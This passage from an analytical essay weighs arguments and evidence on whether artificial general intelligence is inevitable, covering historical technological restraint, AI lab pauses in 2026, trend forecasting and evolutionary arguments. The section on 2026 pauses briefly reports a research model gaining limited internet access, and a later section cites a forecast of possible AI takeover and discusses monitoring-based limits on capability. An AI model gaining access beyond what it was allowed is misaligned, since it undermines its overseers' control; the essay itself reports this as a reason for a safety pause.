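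Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people try. Or it might be within reach, but nobody ever develops it even though other research continues. A permanent worldwide ban on AGI would be an example of the second. The conjecture assumes that no such exception will occur, so it can't prove that a ban would fail. Bostrom also notes that having a capability doesn't mean people will use it.

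### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that attempts to prevent full automation will fail. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their argument has four premises:

1. People discover the order in which technologies appear and do not choose it.
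2. If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent its development fail.
3. AI offers such advantages, because a machine could in principle perform any task.
4. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only assists them.

They support the first premise mainly with multiple discoveries and similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish, which are better evidence for broad kinds of technology than for particular designs. They also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model. The gap was short partly because OpenAI decided to spend a great deal of money on the model.

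The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and other fuels could replace it. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else is as powerful. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers evaded, and American limits on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. In both cases the technology already existed, and governments were trying to stop it spreading. Preventing a technology from being invented could be easier or harder.

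The third premise is about what AI could do once it is good enough. A country with machines that can do any job would probably grow much faster than one without them. But, as with Vinge's argument, this advantage doesn't show that anyone can build such machines.

To support the fourth premise, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps a worker, but every room still requires one, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any workers. This argument is convincing for jobs in which customers care only about the result and the price. It is weaker for jobs in which people want a human being, such as a judge or a priest. AGI could still arrive if the fourth premise were false, since people may decide not to give a machine a job it can do.

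### Objections and replies

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people have steered technology before. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when neither could compete with fossil fuels, and costs fell as production grew. The United States reached the Moon decades before ordinary economic incentives would have taken anyone there. Drago wants developers to build AI that makes workers more productive, early enough for it to compete with AI that replaces them. Like Mechanize, he has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users.

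Drago's examples show that people can speed up a technology's development, which is compatible with Barnett and colleagues' claim that people can't keep a very valuable technology from ever being developed. The Moon landings don't count against that claim because they didn't prevent any technology. Solar power is more relevant, because a good substitute can reduce the demand for something harmful. For this to work with AGI, a collection of narrower systems would have to provide most of the same benefits at a similar price. Drago thinks this is possible but admits that he can't guarantee it.

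Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. If people never develop some technology, defenders of the position can always say that the technology didn't offer a decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism of how the argument is often used, but researchers could make the argument testable by judging the advantage from what governments and companies expected before anyone knew whether they would go ahead. A technology that they expected to be decisive but gave up for good would count against the second premise.

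Ilija Lichkovski objects that a few people at critical moments can change history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Lichkovski argues that a series of many such moments makes technological histories diverge.

A reply by the forum user senyakk, *human agency at stake*, accepts that accidents matter but argues that they mostly affect how long a technology is delayed. For example, Cornelis Drebbel built a steerable submarine in 1620. Nobody used one in combat until more than a century later, but navies eventually got them. This argument works well as long as civilisation survives to try again. Petrov's decision is relevant to that condition because a nuclear war might have ended advanced research for a very long time, or permanently.

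Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. People might learn to act together on a larger scale and then choose among technologies deliberately. The best evidence for this may be the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which every country eventually agreed to phase out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and countries had decades to carry out the plan. An agreement on AGI would probably have to come faster and require giving up more.

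### What people have actually given up

In historical cases of restraint, people adopted a technology late, abandoned it before or after building it, or met the same need with something else. A case is a real problem for the second Mechanize premise only if people abandoned a technology that would have brought a large advantage quickly and had no good substitute.

| Case | What happened | Main substitute | Quick, decisive advantage? |
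|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | The government limited them, then rearmed | Swords, during a long peace | Only after foreign warships came |
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries that considered them stopped | Alliances with nuclear powers | Yes, for some countries |
| Biological weapons | Countries signed a ban, but some cheated | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Doubtful |
| Nuclear power | Some countries slowed or banned it | Fossil fuels, later renewables | No |
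| Human cloning | Many countries banned it | Other ways of having children | No |
| Supersonic airliners | Airlines flew them, then stopped | Slower airliners | No |

Nuclear weapons are the most important case. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas writes that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Competition therefore doesn't force every country to adopt even a very powerful weapon, especially when a country has a nuclear-armed ally. But nine countries still have nuclear weapons, despite the restraint of others. Preventing AGI completely would require every developer capable of building it to hold back.

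The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and an international treaty banned them from 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran an enormous programme. American leaders didn't resume theirs, but they didn't know how large the Soviet one was and already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Sandberg notes that the treaty still has no means of enforcement, though he thinks a strong taboo has limited the spread of these weapons. He also describes a 1995 agreement that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, though few armies seem to have wanted them much.

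Human cloning has been technically plausible for about a generation. Sandberg attributes the success of bans on it to very low demand, and Barnett and colleagues add that any competitive benefit would take decades to appear, because clones have to grow up. Both explanations are plausible, so we can learn little from cloning about a technology that could pay for itself within a year.

The supersonic airliner Concorde clearly benefited passengers by crossing the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but it was loud, burned a lot of fuel and carried only about 100 people. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the American ban, and several companies are trying to build new supersonic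 aircraft, so supersonic passenger travel may have been delayed rather than abandoned.

AI Impacts, a research group, has studied cases that it calls resisted technological temptations. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the term means that someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall on others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses three of them:

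- Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only about a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most experiments.
- Safety rules have made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier. Ethical rules kept researchers from doing so until several vaccines already had approval.

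These examples show that social norms can outweigh very large benefits to society. Korzekwa mainly doubts whether any single company or country could have captured those benefits. A vaccine maker that finished a month sooner, for instance, would have saved many lives but might not have earned much more. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which makes the temptation to develop it stronger.

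Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear plants in the United States and France became cheaper with experience until about 1970, and then more expensive. Korzekwa thinks this was partly because opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants and experiments, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. Delay can therefore cause further delay, at least while alternatives continue to improve.

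Maas believes that technological restraint has been more common than people realise, because the weapons countries built are better known than those they only planned. His cases include atomic aircraft, a Soviet computer network and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. Some of his explanations are open to doubt. For example, he suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited touring, but poor batteries are an obvious alternative explanation.

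One of Maas's cases concerns AI. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. AI researchers later made progress by other routes, so this too was a delay at most. Maas doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy. Long projects are easier to stop when they yield no profitable products along the way, and AI companies have plenty of profitable products.

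### The pauses and proposals of 2026

OpenAI has recently held back some of its own work. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, explaining in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, after it performed poorly in safety tests.

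Its rival Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". If so, competition doesn't determine everything a leading company does from week to week. But the pause lasted only 11 days, which may be much shorter than the company's lead over most rivals, and OpenAI used the time to make further training safer. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it had shelved. These are delays, so they don't show whether a company would give up a capability permanently. A harder test would be whether the company still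 held back after a rival went ahead and began to take its customers.

OpenAI's leaders seem to recognise the problem. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Under the two main principles described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of text prediction calculated from the pretraining loss, together with other tests.

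In Dafoe's terms, such an agreement would weaken competition on one measure, so that a careful company would not fall behind a careless one. That works only if each company believes the others are complying. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

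Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a different plan a few hours earlier. He argues that self-regulation is not enough and wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. According to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

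On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on better measures. But he warned that companies could easily manipulate perplexity. He also warned that a limit based on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity doesn't measure, so their models could keep advancing within the limit.

Neither plan would end AI development, but each would need some of the conditions that have helped earlier bans. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. Training the most capable models currently requires huge data centres, which should help inspectors, though Korzekwa notes that a data centre training AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. The other two conditions are missing,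 since demand is very strong and no single authority governs all the companies and countries involved. Enforcement would become harder if better methods let smaller groups build equally capable systems with ordinary equipment.

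## From past trends to forecasts of general intelligence

Competition may explain why people keep working on AI, but many forecasts of AGI rely on a simpler argument:

1. Some measure of AI capability has risen steadily.
2. It will keep rising.
3. At a certain level, it amounts to AGI.
4. So AGI will come.

The first premise is usually the easiest to check. The second has to specify a pace as well as a direction, because a score can rise forever without reaching 100. This happens if it goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5 and always covers half of the remaining distance. The third is an inference from a number to what machines can do, and a chart cannot justify that inference.

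### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation about chips, on which the number of transistors doubled about every two years. Researchers now also use the name for a general rule that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule for aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how many units people have made so far:

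cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × (total made so far)⁻ᵇ

If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of the total number of units made reduces the cost per unit by 20%. After ten doublings, the total is 1,024 times as large, and the cost per unit is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what it was.

The two laws can look identical on a chart. Suppose total production to date doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, as Moore's law would predict. If factories then stop expanding and make the same number of units every year, the next doubling takes about five years, the one after that about ten, and the third about 19. Under Wright's law the cost now falls more and more slowly, while under Moore's law it keeps falling by 7% a year.

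Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with later data. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction.

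The data therefore can't show whether Moore's law or Wright's law is right, which matters a great deal for inevitability. Nagy and colleagues point out that under Moore's law, progress is "inexorable" because it depends on time and not on anything people control, whereas under Wright's law it depends on how much people produce. To distinguish the two, researchers would need many technologies whose production fell sharply, and the database has hardly any.

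The same test shows that a rule's good fit to past data is weak evidence that it will forecast well. A rule that combined the two laws matched the existing data well but made such poor forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost falls by the usual amount, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever that shock left it. If a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes, then, apart from a correction for short records:

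typical error after *t* years = *K* × √(*t* + *t*² ÷ *m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from error in estimating the drift. With 20 years of data, the typical error is 2.5 times *K* after five years, 3.9 times after ten, 6.3 times after 20 and 11 times after 40. Real errors were roughly 40% larger than this formula gives, because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

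The method worked well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for such runs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs, each from only six years of data and up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as fast as they had expected. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, they used 33 yearly changes. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

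However, they tested only technologies that had improved. They started with 66 and removed 13 that showed no clear fall in cost, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They selected these using the whole record, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen. They also found some evidence that, beyond 11 years, progress was slower than forecast. So the tests support only the modest conclusion that a technology whose cost is already falling will probably keep getting cheaper for another decade or two.

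Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, but Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels without knowing which inventions would reduce it. Forecasting a new kind of technology seems to be harder, because solar panels were already on sale and many small improvements could each lower their price. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* evaluated the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine Technology Review had forecast, and found the magazine's record poor.

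Popper's argument therefore matters more if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet than if it requires only more of the improvements that researchers already make every month. Researchers can reasonably extrapolate from the past pace of those improvements, but that pace is little help in predicting when somebody will have a new idea.

### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

People made this kind of forecast long before computers existed. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked the figure against ocean steamers, which could reach 30,000 horsepower in 1905. Halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought was accurate enough. He considered the law as definite and constant as any in mechanics. At that rate, he wrote, every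 American alive in 2000 would know how to "control unlimited power".

Ten doublings would have multiplied the world's power about a thousandfold in the twentieth century. Energy use actually grew about tenfold, and more efficient engines account for only a small part of the difference. Adams's forecast was wrong even though he had 60 years of good data and had correctly described the trend up to then.

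Henry Adams made a bolder forecast in a 1909 essay published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases and supposed that each lasted the square root of the number of years in the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17 and a half years. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would follow and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the date would be about 2025.

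The formula's result depends on the unit of time, a flaw that more data could not fix. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60. If Adams had counted in months, the electric phase would have lasted only five years and the ethereal phase less than eight months, so thought would have reached its limit before he wrote the essay.

Adams did not know what would happen at the limit. People might gain control of cosmic forces, or thought might stop advancing for a very long time. A year later he drew a gloomier conclusion from a different law of physics. *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (Burich, 1987) describes how he used the dissipation of energy to argue that civilisation was already decaying.

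### Kurzweil, Modis and the S-curve

Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, reports that he expects AI to do everything a person can by 2029, and people to merge with it and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. It also reports that he takes the law as proof that this is "not just likely but inevitable".

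Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off. On the website Edge, he says the overall exponential trend continues because one technology replaces another. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller, they had transistors to replace them. He adds that the pressure to find a replacement increases as the limits of the old technology become clear.

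Pressure to find a replacement doesn't guarantee that there is one, or that it will arrive in time. Jet engines replaced propellers on long flights, but nothing has replaced jet engines, and ordinary airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil extends his law back to the Big Bang, with the formation of atoms, life and brains as earlier stages. Fisher and Severini observe that he ends up treating the growth of order as the purpose of the universe. That would answer the objection only for someone who already believes the universe has this purpose.

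Kurzweil's most persistent critic is Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil places the Singularity beyond a "knee", where growth begins to look explosive. Modis estimates that the knee can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that growth after the knee can increase what people have already achieved only about tenfold.

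The usual S-curve is the logistic curve, which starts out almost exactly exponential. If someone fits an exponential to its beginning and extends it, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the ceiling the logistic curve has reached.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential is too high by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 50% | 100% |
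| 90% | 900% |

If growth follows an S-curve and doubles the total every year early on, it takes about three and a half years to get from 1% of the ceiling to 10%. At that point, an exponential forecast is still only 11% too high. Noise could hide a gap of that size, since solar panel prices typically strayed from their trend by about 15% in a single year. A little over three years later, the forecast is twice as high as the real curve.

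Early data therefore can't show where the ceiling is, which weakens Modis's forecasts as much as Kurzweil's. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected use to level off at around 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put it at about 92% twenty years later. Kurzweil replied to Modis that they disagreed only about how long the S-curves would take to level off.

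Modis later compared the two forecasts with events. According to Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an exponential trend implied milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none had occurred. His logistic curve put the next milestone at around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI and other fields. The comparison depends on what counts as a milestone, and Kurzweil's supporters could nominate the 2017 transformer paper, whose importance became obvious only later.

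Modis may be right that all growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. That would rule out infinite progress but not AGI, because AI could still match people before its progress levels off. For AGI, the level at which progress stops therefore matters more than whether it stops.

### Whether research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

A trend can also slow because each further step takes more effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of technologies with the research effort behind them. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found falling returns in agriculture and cancer research. Fisher and Severini cite their estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate,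 research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady.

Most fields increase research effort by hiring more researchers, but in AI, part of the effort can come from AI itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was contributing to research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of the study, so outsiders can't check it.

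Ideas can become harder to find even as researchers work faster, so faster research doesn't refute Bloom. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Suppose every advance in AI makes the next one require 1.5 times as much work, and the first takes a year. If each advance also doubles the speed of research, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each raises the speed by only 20%, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19.

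Fisher and Severini call the first kind of world, where progress accelerates, a singularity and the second stagnation, with a steady state in between. In a singularity, the arithmetic would fit infinitely many advances into four years. Something would have to slow progress before then, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take a fixed time to run. METR's findings suggest that AI research was accelerating in this way in 2026, but they don't show how long that can continue.

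### AI forecasts in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and no one in the field was reporting a plateau on this measure.

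METR's measure, the time horizon, has a more natural unit. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. The time horizon is the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, according to the definition W. F. Twyman quotes in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* An agent with an 80% time horizon of three hours should complete four in five of the tasks that take an expert three hours.

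Forecasters mostly underestimated both how fast AI would progress and how long that pace would last. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
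| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

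These failures are listed separately, but they are not fully independent. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong guess about the pace could therefore make many forecasts too low at once, and a slowdown could have made them all too high.

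Forecasters have also had some successes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were close on most benchmarks. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

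Detailed scenarios have also been surprisingly accurate. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post describing the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the post got most of the main developments right up to 2025, though the wave of AI propaganda it predicted did not appear. Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI reaches the human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

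On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update that moved its AI forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

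In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz gives the first of these events a somewhat less than 50% chance for 2027. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. Forecasts that shift by a year or two after one report should have wide margins of error, even if each shift was reasonable at the time.

### What level amounts to AGI

None of these measures has a threshold for AGI. A model that scores 174 on Epoch's index did better on a set of tests than one that scores 169, but nobody has shown that a score of 200 or 250 would mean matching people across a wide range of tasks. A single score can also hide gaps. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 overall on Hendrycks's definition of AGI, but zero for storing new memories.

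Time horizons are easier to interpret, but the forecast date for AGI still depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the 80% horizon is now six hours, and AGI means being able to do a month's work, or about 170 hours. That requires nearly five doublings, which take about 19 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 34 if it doubles every seven. If AGI means a year's work, or 2,000 hours, it requires more than eight doublings, which take about 34 or 59 months at the same two rates. The earliest and latest of these dates are more than three years apart, even though they all assume the same current capabilities.

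The tasks also come from software, where results are fairly easy to check. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI would struggle to outperform people in work where nobody has good information about the best outcome, because it would have to learn from what people do. AI's mathematical discoveries show that learning from people doesn't by itself limit a system to human performance, but they don't refute Acemoglu, since a computer can check a proof. A trend in software tasks can't show whether AI will make similar progress in management or design.

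Extending the trend in any one number far enough also produces nonsense. Twyman relays a calculation that Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the whole world by early 2028 if it kept growing at its early 2026 pace. The revenue figures were real, but no company can earn more than there is to spend. A forecaster who extends a curve needs some reason to think it will reach the relevant level before it meets such a limit.

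### From likely to inevitable

Fisher and Severini sort participants in this debate by their confidence in long-range forecasts. Transformationalists expect AI to transform society, and skeptics doubt it.

| Position | View | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | The transformation is certain | Vinge, Kurzweil and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI |
| Weak transformationalist | It is likely, if certain conditions hold | Bostrom |
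| Weak skeptic | Long-range forecasting can work, but the transformationalists use the wrong model | Modis and the systems theorist Graeme Snooks |
| Strong skeptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead | Acemoglu and the philosopher Margaret Boden |

Adams fits best in the first row when he writes about coal. Todd and the AI Futures Project belong in the second row because both give probabilities and the Project also states its main condition. Snooks accuses transformationalists of historicism, the belief Popper attacked. The charge is fair against Kurzweil, but it is much weaker against someone who gives a 50% chance and explains what would change that estimate.

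Fisher and Severini suspect that people who hold the weak position still rely on the strong one without saying so. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected arguments from the Singularity and relied on surveys of experts instead. But in the more recent survey, only 31% of those contacted replied, and most of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. This is a reasonable criticism of opinion surveys, though it applies less to forecasts like those Todd checked against later events.

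Even a perfect forecasting record would support only the claim that progress is likely under similar conditions. All the AI forecasts Todd scored came due while investment was growing, chips were available and no government had stopped the leading companies. They can't show what would have happened under other conditions, just as Nagy's data can't show what happens to costs when production stops growing.

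The conditions also affect the overall probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance of AGI by some date if nobody slows development down, and a 10% chance if governments do. If the chance of a slowdown is one in five, the overall chance of AGI is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. If the chance of a slowdown rises to one in two, the overall chance falls to 50%, even though the technology hasn't changed. Quoting only the 90% figure leaves out the chance that governments will decide to slow development.

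Forecasts can change those decisions. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. A prediction can also help prevent the event. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause until alignment and security have improved a lot. If governments imposed a pause, his forecast could turn out wrong even if he was right about what would have happened without one.

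## Arguments that general intelligence must be possible, or cannot be

All these forecasts assume that people can build AGI. Some philosophers argue that human evolution is good evidence for this assumption, while other researchers argue on mathematical grounds that it is false. Both sides sometimes blur three claims: that AGI is possible in principle, that known methods can achieve it, and that people are bound to build it. For example, a crewed flight to another star breaks no known law of physics, but no known method would get the crew there alive. A crewed flight to Mars is probably within reach of known methods, but people may never decide to go.

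### The argument from evolution

Nature has already produced general intelligence at least once. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, builds an argument on this fact:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He doesn't count everything that could prevent AI as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. If people lack the ability to create AI, the second premise is false.

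Someone might object that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck. Chalmers therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who makes this objection must then reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept.

The second premise is harder to defend. Chalmers reasons that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to get the same result much faster. But evolution also produced trees, which build themselves from seeds, and no engineer can yet make one from scratch. The first premise supports only the claim that human-level intelligence is possible in principle. Whether people can produce it within centuries depends on their methods. In 2010 Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than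 half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers also argues from brain emulation. If the brain is a machine, and people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the result will be AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any computer could do everything a human mind does. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could perhaps build a machine that uses them too.

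The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raise a different objection, that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he avoids the dispute here by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A machine that acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

### How much computing a rerun would need

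Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the evolutionary argument. In one, evolution's success in producing intelligence is a sign that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the other, engineers copy evolution by running a simulated version on fast computers.

They test the second version with a rough calculation. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and a fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, so insects have at most about 10²⁴ neurons in total. Allowing ten times as many for all animals gives 10²⁵. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life, which is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The simplest neuron models need about one calculation per second per neuron, and the most detailed need about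 10 billion.

These figures imply between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give the lower end as 10³¹, a thousand times less than their inputs suggest. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of progress at that rate would have multiplied the supercomputer's speed by about 10¹⁵, barely reaching 10³¹.

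Engineers could avoid much of this effort. Evolution also selected for resistance to parasites, kept producing mutations that were always lethal, and often favoured smaller brains because they need less energy. A programmer could select directly for intelligence, in a much simpler environment than a forest or an ocean. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they found no good way to estimate them. They therefore doubt that the second version of the argument works.

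### Whether evolution was lucky

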